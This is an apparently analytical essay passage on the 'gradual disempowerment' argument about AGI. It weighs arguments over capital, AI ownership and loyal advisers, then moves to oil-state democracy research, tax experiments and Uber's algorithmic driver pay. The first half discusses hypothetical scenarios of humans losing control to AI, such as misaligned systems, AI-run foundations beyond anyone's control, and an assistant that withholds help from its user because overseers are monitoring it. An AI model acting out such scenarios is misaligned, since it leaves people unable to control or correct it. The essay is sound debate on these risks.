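Davidson accepted that wages might disappear, but argued that the money would then go to the people who own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income is capital income and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, Davidson expected competition to push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, since anyone can add more of it, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax away more than half of any AI income and give it to people. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because they could have AI invest for them, much as people now hand money to a venture capital fund.

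On this view, humanity as a whole loses control for good only if AI systems don't do what their owners and users want, or if a few people end up with nearly all the power. Davidson took the concentration of power seriously and agreed that economic forces point strongly towards it, but he doubted that the people at the top would lose their power as well. He roughly guessed that this outcome, in which AI still does what its owners want, was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

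Which side is right about the people at the top hardly matters to somebody who owns very little, because income could go entirely to humans and still reach only a few thousand of them. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that present imbalances of power could grow and then become permanent, because people would find it harder to rise far above the resources they started with. The warning is not about poverty, since a rich enough government could pay everyone an income.

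To spread ownership, Davidson proposed that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns, which would give them an income that no parliament had to renew each year. At a return of 4 percent, replacing a $40,000 wage would take $1 million per person. No government could hand that out today, though one with an economy like that in the last row of the table might be able to.

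### What a saver without wages depends on

One reply in defense of the gradual disempowerment argument compares a person who earns $40,000 from work and $10,000 from savings with another who lives entirely on $50,000 of investment returns. If the state seizes their savings, the worker loses a fifth of their income and the investor loses all of it. Such a seizure might therefore leave a society of investors with nothing, while working people could recover from it.

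Davidson objected that property already depends completely on the state, so moving from wages to capital adds no new dependence. He is right about property, but the move would still make people more dependent on the state. Most people today also earn wages, and they may stop working if the government robs them. People who live only on their savings can't make that threat.

Kulveit notes that owning something often means that a government or company has a row about you in a database. The row is worth something as long as someone is able and willing to enforce it. If the state became less responsive, as the feedback argument implies it would, savers would have the least influence over it when they most needed its protection.

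Economists usually take that protection for granted in their models, and Kulveit thinks this makes many of the models misleading about a world with AGI. His examples are Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Economists tend to model AI as equipment that never owns anything or consumes anything for its own ends. They also treat people's preferences as fixed, even though a more capable system might easily change them. Kulveit doesn't object to narrow models with stated assumptions, but he does object when their conclusions are repeated in blog posts and policy debates without those assumptions. He calculates that if a conclusion depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6 percent.

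One economist who joined the discussion of *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* largely agreed, and blamed academic publishing. The economist said that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk, so a small change to an established model is far easier to publish than a paper that questions its foundations. Another participant defended the models, arguing that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share don't fail just because some AI systems consume things or influence what people want. They thought Trammell's paper needed a short disclaimer that it assumes AI alignment works and that law and markets survive, but not a list of ten assumptions.

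Kulveit's arithmetic treats the ten assumptions as independent, but stable property, honest courts and collectable taxes would probably hold or fail together. If the ten reduce to two independent assumptions, each with the same 60 percent chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 36 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for all ten. That is still too low to plan a society around. The models can be right about how much income goes to capital without settling who will be able to keep it. Kulveit named Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake.

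### Owning without controlling

Kulveit did not accept that ownership and aligned AI would be enough to protect people, because "alignment" leaves open whose wishes the AI follows. He imagined a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, since human trustees would be less reliable. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests the income. The philanthropist may later regret this but cannot regain control. The AI is doing what the philanthropist asked, and no living person receives the money or has a say in how the foundation uses it. If enough wealth went into arrangements like this, people could end up owning almost nothing even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. This is a thought experiment, and a legislature that still answered to people could forbid such foundations or limit how long they last.

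People can also keep the title to something after losing control of it. Proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument give the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from 13th-century customs offices. Early kings had a lot of say over what those offices collected and could use the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he has very little to do with it. Shareholders in an economy run by AI might similarly have profits booked to them but no practical say.

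Another participant replied that this was a strange example of power slipping away unnoticed. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded. His son regained the throne with more restrictions, and James II lost it after another fight with Parliament. Then the American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs peacefully gave up their remaining power, but they had seen what could happen to kings who resisted. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is much closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

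The rejoinder is historically sound, and it shows that the monarchy is not a precedent for losing power painlessly. But it doesn't refute the narrower point that people can keep legal title for centuries after they lose control. Someone else in the discussion noted that medieval kings never had as much power as the law gave them. They stayed on the throne because the nobles needed someone to settle their disputes, so even a king's position depended on being useful.

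The English aristocracy is a better precedent, and one of the paper's co-authors has used it. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections, and could see what was happening. The new wealth still grew up mostly outside their estates, and they lost their place without anyone having to confiscate their land. People who buy a broad selection of today's companies and wait could have the same problem, since the companies that matter later may not be in it.

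Matthew Barnett, commenting on the day the paper appeared, drew the opposite lesson from the aristocracy's decline. Most people don't regard that decline as bad, and Barnett asked whether a peaceful decline of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. The comparison is less comforting for anyone who cares which people or beings gain, because the aristocracy lost power to other humans.

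### Buying shares in the AI companies

In the exchange with Davidson, a defender of the paper pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Securities law generally reserved shares in private companies for wealthy or professional investors. Most people were already missing out on the new wealth, as the aristocrats had.

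This kind of barrier can be temporary. Once a private company lists on a stock market, anyone with a brokerage account and enough money for a share can own part of it.

The reply is stronger as a point about timing. By the time the public can buy shares, founders, staff and private investors have already received the gains from earlier growth. People with no savings can't buy shares at any stage.

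Davidson's side also argued that rules that keep ordinary people out of private companies keep AI systems out too. On this view, any advantage from the rules goes to the humans who are allowed in, so the rules are evidence that power is concentrating among people, not that humanity is losing it.

### Would a loyal adviser sound the alarm?

If AI systems were truthful and did what their users wanted, they could presumably warn people who were losing control. Davidson found it hard to see how the presidents of the US and China or the heads of the AI companies could be disempowered under those conditions. These leaders would want honest advice and could get it, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement.

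Loyal AI might not protect people, mainly because people can see a problem coming and still be unable to stop it. Suppose two rival countries each score 3 if both keep humans in charge, and 2 if both hand control to AI. If only one hands over control, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Whatever the other does, each country scores higher by handing over control, so both do and end up with 2 instead of 3. A perfectly loyal adviser could explain this to both governments, but their incentives would stay the same.

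Davidson replied that rivals like these face each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the example, a country that breaks the agreement gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in every later round, because the other side then breaks it too. A country does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But this holds only if the other side can see the break and has time to respond. If the first country to hand over control gained a permanent military lead, later rounds might not matter.

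Checking the other side could be hard even with excellent AI. In constructing the strongest version of an argument he was criticising, Davidson imagined one country's AI having to inspect all of another's training data and code to be sure it would keep a promise. The second country would refuse, fearing that the inspector would pass on secrets. One of the paper's co-authors argued that talks could also fail even if everybody wanted a deal, because the gains from cooperation have to be divided and no division is obviously the right one.

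The same co-author thought leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI would take over their domain and do as it pleased. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, because those who declined would fall behind. Davidson answered that this scenario quietly reintroduced misalignment, since a leader with a loyal AI could hand control to a system that kept representing their interests. The co-author disagreed, arguing that people already trade the long term for the short term and that a more powerful tool lets them do more of it.

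A critic of the paper doubted that coordination was needed at all, arguing that leaders who care about their own power will refuse arrangements that take it away, and that those who don't will be replaced by others who do. This is a strong argument about leaders, but it offers much less to everyone else, whose AI advisers might be weaker than those of a company or government and might be limited in what they could say. One participant imagined an assistant telling its user that the only remedy was drastic reform of the government, then declining to help because government-aligned overseers were monitoring it, and instead suggesting something for the user's mental health.

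That joke depends on whom the AI is loyal to. The authors' side expected a government's AI systems to serve the institution, not the officials who run it. Officials would gradually end up just approving what the systems had decided. If the systems obeyed the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and the reply predicted that both citizens and the state itself would fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice in time and change the instructions, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, which include protecting its people. The authors' side thought he misunderstood who is in charge today, because the person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than they control it.

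## Do governments listen less when they need taxpayers less?

Even if AI systems did what the state wanted, the state might stop serving its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. No such government exists yet. The closest precedent is the oil state, which also has a large income that most of its people do not help produce.

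Political scientists call a government that doesn't have to raise money from its people a rentier state, after the rentier, who lives off property instead of work. According to the rentier-state hypothesis, such governments are less accountable to their people.

### How oil money could replace consent

Many historians believe that parliaments gained power in early modern England and France because kings needed more revenue and their subjects wanted something in return. A ruler can force some people to pay, but collecting taxes is much easier when most people cooperate.

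Suppose a government needs $10 billion a year and gets $9 billion of it from taxpayers. If a fifth of them refuse to pay, it loses 18 percent of its budget. If oil brings in $9 billion and taxpayers provide only $1 billion, the same refusal costs it 2 percent. Equally angry taxpayers therefore have far less leverage in the oil state.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes how oil money could let a government listen less to its people. The government can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax have less reason to ask how the money is spent. It can also buy loyalty with public jobs, subsidies and favours. It may use its wealth to stop businesses and civic groups from becoming independent enough to organise against it. If people demand a say anyway, it can afford a larger security force.

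Governments don't always cut taxes when they gain other revenue. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* found that Indonesian districts that began receiving natural resource revenue after a 1999 reform spent more but did not lower local taxes. Taxation doesn't always lead to representation either. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy.

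### Oil states compared with other countries

Ross tested the hypothesis on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. The model predicts a country's score from its circumstances five years earlier, including its previous score, its income and its oil exports. It also allows for the Muslim share of the population and for membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two terms that matter most here are:

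change in score = −0.035 × oil exports (% of the economy) + 0.92 × change in log income per person

Oil exports made up about 45 percent of the economy in Kuwait and Nigeria in the 1990s, so the oil term lowers their scores by about 1.5 points. But finding oil also makes a country richer, which raises its score. If a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 each discovers a field worth $10 billion a year, its economy grows from $16 billion to $26 billion, and oil makes up 38 percent of it. The oil term lowers the country's score by about 1.3 points and the extra income raises it by about 0.4, a net loss of 0.9. If people had earned $8,000 each to begin with, the net loss from the same field would have been less than 0.2 points.

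Low taxation seems to explain only part of this. Countries that got more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits tended to become more democratic, and controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. The link with taxes disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one. The tax measure also includes company taxes, so it doesn't show whether a government depends on its voters or on a few large firms. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, as the hypothesis predicts, but did not have noticeably more soldiers.

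The harder problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. A large share are in the Middle East, where almost every government has been authoritarian since independence. When Ross allowed for differences between world regions, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 40 percent but remained statistically significant. He mentions in a footnote that the effect lost significance when the model gave each country its own baseline.

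### Oil states compared with their own past

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) collected data going back to 1800 and asked whether countries became less democratic as their own resource income grew. Comparing Venezuela with its own past, for example, rules out explanations based on fixed features such as its colonial history.

They looked closely at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, only eight became less democratic, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. In combined data from 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly higher democracy scores. They concluded there was no resource curse.

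Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected, among other things, that a country's own past is a poor guide to what would have happened without oil, because democracy was spreading around the world at the time. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented to show the problem.

| | 1975 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
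| Country with oil | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Country without oil | 25 | 65 | +40 |

The oil country was 5 points less democratic than the other country in 1975 and 30 points less democratic in 2005. This suggests that oil held it back by 25 points, provided the two would otherwise have developed in the same way. Someone who compared the countries only in 2005 could blame oil for all 30 points. Someone who looked only at the oil country could conclude that oil helped, or at least did no harm, because the country became more democratic over the period.

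This objection applies to the country-by-country half of Haber and Menaldo's work. In their combined models, they did include countries without oil, but they assumed that oil had the same effect in every period since 1800. Andersen and Ross argued that this could not be right, because governments received hardly any oil money for most of that time. By today's standard for a significant producer, at least $100 of oil per person, only four countries qualified in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the oil fields or forced the companies to accept worse terms. One estimate cited by Andersen and Ross is that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

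If the rentier-state hypothesis is right, oil should start to harm democracy when governments begin to receive the revenue from it. Andersen and Ross found roughly this. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it. The pattern held when Andersen and Ross gave each country its own baseline and allowed for the spread of democracy within regions.

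The size of the effect is much less certain. With 1980 as the turning point, a large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. The drop was 4.7 points with 1984 as the turning point. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because the averages include democracies, where other studies find no effect. They also concede they can't prove that nationalisation caused the change. It is the best available explanation because it accounts for the timing, but oil prices and world politics changed in the same years.

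There are also regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, still considered there to be robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil makes any government stop listening.

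### When a government starts asking for taxes

Cross-country data can't easily show whether taxes themselves make people more demanding. Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, offered an unusual chance to find out. In 2015, the national government split up the country's provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory along with about 40 percent of its revenue. The provincial government then decided to collect a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid. This reversed the usual rentier-state pattern, because the government turned to its citizens when it lost its resource money.

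The government agreed to choose at random which neighbourhoods its collectors would visit in 2016, so *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) could compare them with the rest. Collectors went from door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. In the 356 neighbourhoods that Weigel could study, 11.6 percent of owners paid where collectors visited, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere.

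Weigel then measured whether people would go to some trouble to be heard. Researchers surveyed 2,913 property owners and invited many of them to public meetings with provincial officials. The researchers also handed out forms for rating the government, which people had to take to a box in the city centre. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. The tax campaign raised meeting attendance by 4.5 percentage points and form returns by 2.4 points. The share who did at least one rose by about 5 points, or 31 percent. On average, eight months had passed since the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

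People who had paid were no more likely to take part than people who had not. Weigel's best explanation is that residents were bargaining. At the meetings, most comments were demands for better services or more say in exchange for paying in future, and one resident complained about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Refusing to pay is only a threat if the government wants the money. Bargaining alone can't explain why some people paid and still took part. They may have concluded from the campaign that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth talking to.

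The other experiment took place in Blora, a poor Indonesian district with oil and gas that gets most of its budget from the central government. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, randomly assigned 1,863 adults in 93 villages to different versions of a budgeting exercise. People in the tax group earned 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, for taking part and handed back 4,000 as a pretend tax. People in the windfall group earned 10,000 and kept it all, so both groups ended up with the same amount. A canvasser explained to the windfall group that most of the district's money came from central transfers and natural resources. Half of each group then learned how the district spent its budget, including that only about 30 percent went directly on programmes and services for citizens.

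The tax made people somewhat more likely to want to learn more about the budget (81 percent, compared with 76 percent in the windfall group), but no more likely to contact the district government. Everyone received a postcard to tell the government that they were satisfied or that it should do better, and about 78 percent of each group walked to a mailbox to return it. Among people who had not seen the spending figures, however, those who had paid the tax were more critical. The share asking for improvement exceeded the share expressing satisfaction by 77 percentage points in the tax group and 71 points in the windfall group.

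That difference disappeared among people who had seen the figures. The windfall group became more critical, with a net score of 78 percent against the tax group's 75 percent, a gap small enough to be chance. Once people knew about wasted money, they cared about it even if it had never been theirs. If this holds more widely, publishing clear accounts could replace some of the scrutiny a country loses when its citizens stop paying tax. Loomas and colleagues later reran the analysis with Paler's data and reproduced seven of its eight main claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

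Both effects are modest, and Paler's comes from a pretend payment of 40 cents. Kananga's tax was real, but it was the first that most residents had faced. ICTD, the International Centre for Tax and Development, points out that the experiment can't show whether people stay as engaged once they are used to paying. These studies also don't show that officials listened, because they measured what citizens did, and a government could hold a well-attended meeting without changing anything as a result.

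A real tax rise can provoke a much stronger reaction. In August 2025, the head of Pati, a district in the same province as Blora, tried to raise a local tax by 250 percent. The Jakarta Post's *Pati revolt a real test of Prabowo's austerity measures* (2025) reports that protests grew into demands for the leader's impeachment. The district dropped the plan, but a reported 100,000 people still turned out on 13 August. The central government had provided about three-quarters of Pati's revenue that year, so relying mostly on outside money had not made its people passive. *Balancing Purse and Peace* (Krause, 2024) suggests that fear of such unrest may keep governments in poor countries from raising taxes at all. Income from AI would give these governments another reason not to raise taxes.

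### How far the comparison with AI goes

A government funded by oil doesn't need taxpayers, but it still needs workers and soldiers. Ross cites research showing that Iran's government spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979. The shah fell that year anyway, after oil workers went on strike and the army stopped defending the regime. If AI could also replace workers and soldiers, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the danger would be greater than the history of oil states suggests.

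Wealth from AI might also come without some of the social changes that usually make rich countries more democratic. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic growth promotes democracy partly by moving people into specialised jobs, where their skills give them bargaining power against elites. Oil can make a country rich without creating many such jobs, and AI could even eliminate existing ones as it increases wealth.

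The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from countries that were democratic before they found oil. Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Britain, the United States or Norway, which had already been a parliamentary democracy for generations. Andersen and Ross cite later research which found that oil helps dictatorships survive but does not, on average, weaken democracies. On this evidence, AI revenue would be most dangerous for people who already have no vote, because it could help their rulers resist pressure for change.

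Norway is only a partial test, though. Oil exports were 13 percent of its economy in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait, and most Norwegian adults kept working and paying tax. Its experience suggests that a democracy can handle a large income from sources other than its citizens while its government still needs them. It can't show what would happen if most voters had no earnings to tax.

A government that taxed AI companies would depend on them for revenue, whereas an oil state with its own wells does not depend on anyone in this way. If governments listen to whoever pays them, as the theory of tax bargaining holds, the companies could ask for favourable laws in return for their money or threaten to move elsewhere. Citizens would then compete for the government's attention with the firms that paid for their public services.

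## Uber in Britain: pay set trip by trip

Uber's business in Britain still depends on about 100,000 human drivers, but this doesn't give them much leverage. Uber rarely needs any particular driver, and since 2023 it has known far more than the drivers do about what each passenger pays and what share the driver gets.

### From one price to two

When Uber launched in Britain, it charged passengers for the distance and duration of each trip and kept a fixed share of the fare, known as its take rate, which was 20 percent at first and later 25. Because the take rate was fixed, a higher fare always meant more money for the driver, so drivers had little reason to complain when Uber charged passengers more.

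In February 2023, Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. Software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. It uses the start and end points, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. A driver may get less than half the fare on one trip and more than the whole fare on the next. Uber had already made a similar change to driver pay in several large US cities, as The Markup reported in *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022).

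British drivers see their own pay before they accept a trip, but not the passenger's fare. Uber removed fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Before the ban, one driver learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers the average share of fares it keeps each week, but it still doesn't show the split for individual trips.

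Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on how drivers behave. A company that did this well could learn the lowest pay each driver would accept, like the firm in the earlier bargaining example that offered $13 for work worth $40. The chief executive was describing an intention, and nobody outside Uber can easily check how close the company is to achieving it.

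### What the drivers' own records show

Data protection law in Britain and the EU lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made such requests for 258 Uber drivers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used the data to reconstruct more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no number linking a trip to its payment, so the researchers had to match trips to payments by time. They also met 15 drivers to find out what was worth measuring.

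In 2021, the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available to accept a trip. Uber still pays them only for the time they spend driving to a passenger and carrying one. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract what drivers spend on fuel, insurance and maintenance.

| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
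|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Implied share of logged-in time that Uber pays for | 60% | 53% | |

The last row, which is the first divided by the second, suggests that most of the loss came from waiting. If Uber had still been paying for 60 percent of drivers' time, pay per hour logged in would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14. This is a rough calculation from averages, but Binns and colleagues also found directly that waiting time had risen. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for a trip than carrying passengers.

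An extra driver waiting for work costs Uber very little and gives passengers a faster pick-up, but the driver pays for the fuel and loses the time. Drivers at the meeting blamed a recruitment campaign, which one of them thought had added 10,000 people. They were also reluctant to turn down a poor offer, because somebody else would take it and because they suspected that the app sent fewer trips to drivers who refused offers. One said that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". The number of other drivers may therefore have weakened their position more than the pricing software did.

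Binns and colleagues looked separately at 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began. Afterwards, 93 of them earned less per hour and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay for the group fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one among all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike those in the table, are not adjusted for inflation.

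The two groups had earned similar amounts before 2023, and neither experience nor hours worked clearly explains why their earnings later diverged. The drivers who did better accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, and slightly more of their trips paid them about 76 percent of the fare.

### How an average can hide a larger cut

Uber has said that its take rate remained stable for many years. The study supports this in one sense, because the mean take rate across trips after the change was still 25 percent. But the median was 29 percent. Trips on which Uber kept very little or lost money pulled the mean down.

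A mean across trips also gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one. Suppose Uber takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare:

| | Fare | Take rate | Uber keeps | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trip | £10 | 10% | £1 | £9 |
| Expensive trip | £40 | 40% | £16 | £24 |
| Both trips | £50 | 25% on average | £17 | £33 |

The average take rate per trip is 25 percent, but Uber keeps 34 percent of the total fares. With a fixed commission of 25 percent it would have kept £12.50, so the drivers are £4.50 worse off. A weekly average of this kind would not show the difference.

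Binns and colleagues found the same pattern in the real trips. The higher the fare per minute, the larger Uber's share tended to be, and the less the driver earned per minute. They also calculated that the amount Uber had left after paying the driver, for each hour that drivers spent on trips, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. This amount isn't profit, since Uber has other costs.

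Dynamic pricing probably doesn't account for the whole rise. Uber's commission was only 20 percent until 2021, so its take rate was lower for part of the earlier period. Prices in Britain also rose steeply between the two periods, and the paper does not state whether the surplus figures are adjusted for inflation. The year just before the change is missing because, for a year from February 2022, the fare field in Uber's files did not match what passengers had paid.

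### Can drivers still predict their pay?

Experienced drivers learn which places and times pay well. To see whether that knowledge had lost its value, Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance, duration and time of day. They then tested the models on trips from other years. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative score means it did worse.

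| Model trained on trips from | Tested on trips from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

A model trained on 2021 trips predicted pay well in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips was useless in 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips worked well again in 2024. Pay under dynamic pricing therefore follows patterns, and drivers might gradually learn them if Uber kept the system unchanged for long enough. That would be harder for drivers than for the researchers, who had pooled many drivers' records.

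The third row complicates this account because the model trained on 2017 trips did well on 2023 trips, which it should not have done if pay had completely broken with the past. Several other old models also did well on 2024 trips, although the paper describes predictions from data before 2022 as consistently poor. The extreme score of −54 may mean that some fields in Uber's data changed meaning or scale, as the fare field did. The variable take rate is better evidence that pay became less predictable for drivers, because they no longer know Uber's share of every fare.

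### Uber's response and the limits of the study

Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop* (2025). It said its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that their weekly summaries clearly show what Uber and the driver each received. That total doesn't contradict the study, because it can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours. Uber also calculates the take rate in its summaries differently from the study, subtracting passenger discounts and charges such as London's congestion fee from its share.

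The sample is a more serious problem. The 258 drivers are about 0.25% of Uber's UK workforce, and all of them had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices. Drivers with complaints may have been more likely to sign up. The sample had a similar mix of men and women to London's private-hire drivers, but was somewhat younger.

Binns and colleagues also say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed around the same time, and any of these could have lengthened the wait between trips. The uneven take rates, by contrast, follow directly from calculating fares and pay separately.

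### Three drivers in the United States

*Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Len Sherman of Columbia Business School found a much larger shift when he studied about 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. In Uber's early years, these drivers kept 80 to 85 percent of what passengers paid. Their share fell to about 60 percent after Uber cut pay before its 2019 stock market listing. Since Uber introduced algorithmic pricing in mid-2022, fares have risen while the drivers' pay has stagnated, and Sherman estimates that Uber's share of fares now exceeds 50 percent in some cities.

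Uber disputes this and reported an average take rate of 21 percent for the third quarter of 2025, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. Part of the gap arises because Uber deducts insurance and outside fees before calculating its take. Suppose a passenger pays $100, the driver gets $45, and Uber attributes $35 to insurance and other costs. Uber could then say it kept $20, while Sherman would count $55.

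Sherman tested whether such deductions track real costs by comparing 100 almost identical trips one driver made along the same 60-mile route. The insurance and operating costs Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50 per trip, and the day, time and type of service did not explain the variation. Reported costs were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less, which is hard to explain if they reflect the risk of the journey. This pattern is a good reason to distrust Uber's 21 percent as a measure of what drivers give up, though we can't tell from one driver's trips how the company assigns costs across the country.

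The US and British studies both found that Uber's share of fares rose after it separated fares from pay, but a sample of three drivers is too small to show by how much.

### Pooling data and going to court

A driver who has only their own records can't tell whether a bad month was due to bad luck or a change in the system, but pooling records from many drivers makes it possible. The British study relied on a legal right that any driver can use, though the work was slow. Binns and colleagues warn that getting platforms to answer often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Such research also depends on what a company chooses to record, as the missing year of fares shows.

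American drivers have pooled their data as well. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collects trip records from volunteers. Across 76,625 rides by 45 Colorado drivers between 2017 and 2024, the take rate was about 30 percent, lower than the drivers had thought. Binns and colleagues credit the project with influencing a Colorado law that makes platforms tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

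In Europe, campaigners are using the data to seek compensation. Worker Info Exchange International has filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, including the UK (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). European data protection law restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the group claims that Uber makes such decisions when it sets pay and allocates trips by algorithm.

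Oxera, an economics consultancy, estimated for the claimants that dynamic pay had cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and lowered their real hourly pay by £3.44. The hourly figure is close to the £3.14 in the British study, but the two estimates are not independent because Worker Info Exchange supplied the data for that study and its international organisation commissioned Oxera's. A litigation funder is paying for the case and could receive up to a quarter of any compensation, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*.

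In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for suspending or removing drivers with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL. The fine followed a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and plans to appeal, Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The pay case may be harder to win, because Uber can argue that drivers are free to refuse a badly paid trip, whereas a driver whose account it has closed can't work on the platform at all.

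### Who pays for the waiting?

A minimum wage protects drivers only during the hours that count as working time. From 2020 to 2024, the drivers in the British study averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition of working time and £15.98 by the tribunal's.

Suppose the minimum is £12 an hour, and a driver logs in for 40 hours but spends only 20 of them driving to passengers or carrying them. If the minimum covers just those 20 hours, it guarantees £240, or £6 for each hour logged in. Under that rule, Uber can let more drivers join without owing any of them more. If the minimum covers all 40 hours, it guarantees £480, and each idle driver adds to Uber's costs.

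The second rule would give Uber a reason to keep waiting times short. It might limit how many drivers could log in, in which case some would lose work or flexible hours, or it might raise fares. Binns and colleagues suggest arranging set hours in advance, since demand for transport is fairly predictable. The 2021 ruling favoured the wider definition, but Uber has only partly complied. In the data from Binns and colleagues, average hourly pay has been roughly flat since 2016 after inflation, with no sign of a lasting rise after the ruling, though the study was not designed to measure the ruling's effect.

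Britain's Trades Union Congress wants a ban on dynamic pricing, according to BHRRC's *UK Trades Union Congress report calls for ban on dynamic pricing*. Workers who gave evidence to the union federation compared their pay to gambling. A return to a fixed commission would let drivers see Uber's share again and earn more when fares rise, but it would not address unpaid waiting, which seems to account for most of the fall in pay per hour logged in.

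### The EU's law on platform work

The EU has tried to deal with employment status and algorithms together. Its governments adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024, with only Germany abstaining (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law will presume that the worker is an employee, and the platform will have to prove otherwise. Without this presumption, workers would have to prove their status against a company that holds most of the evidence.

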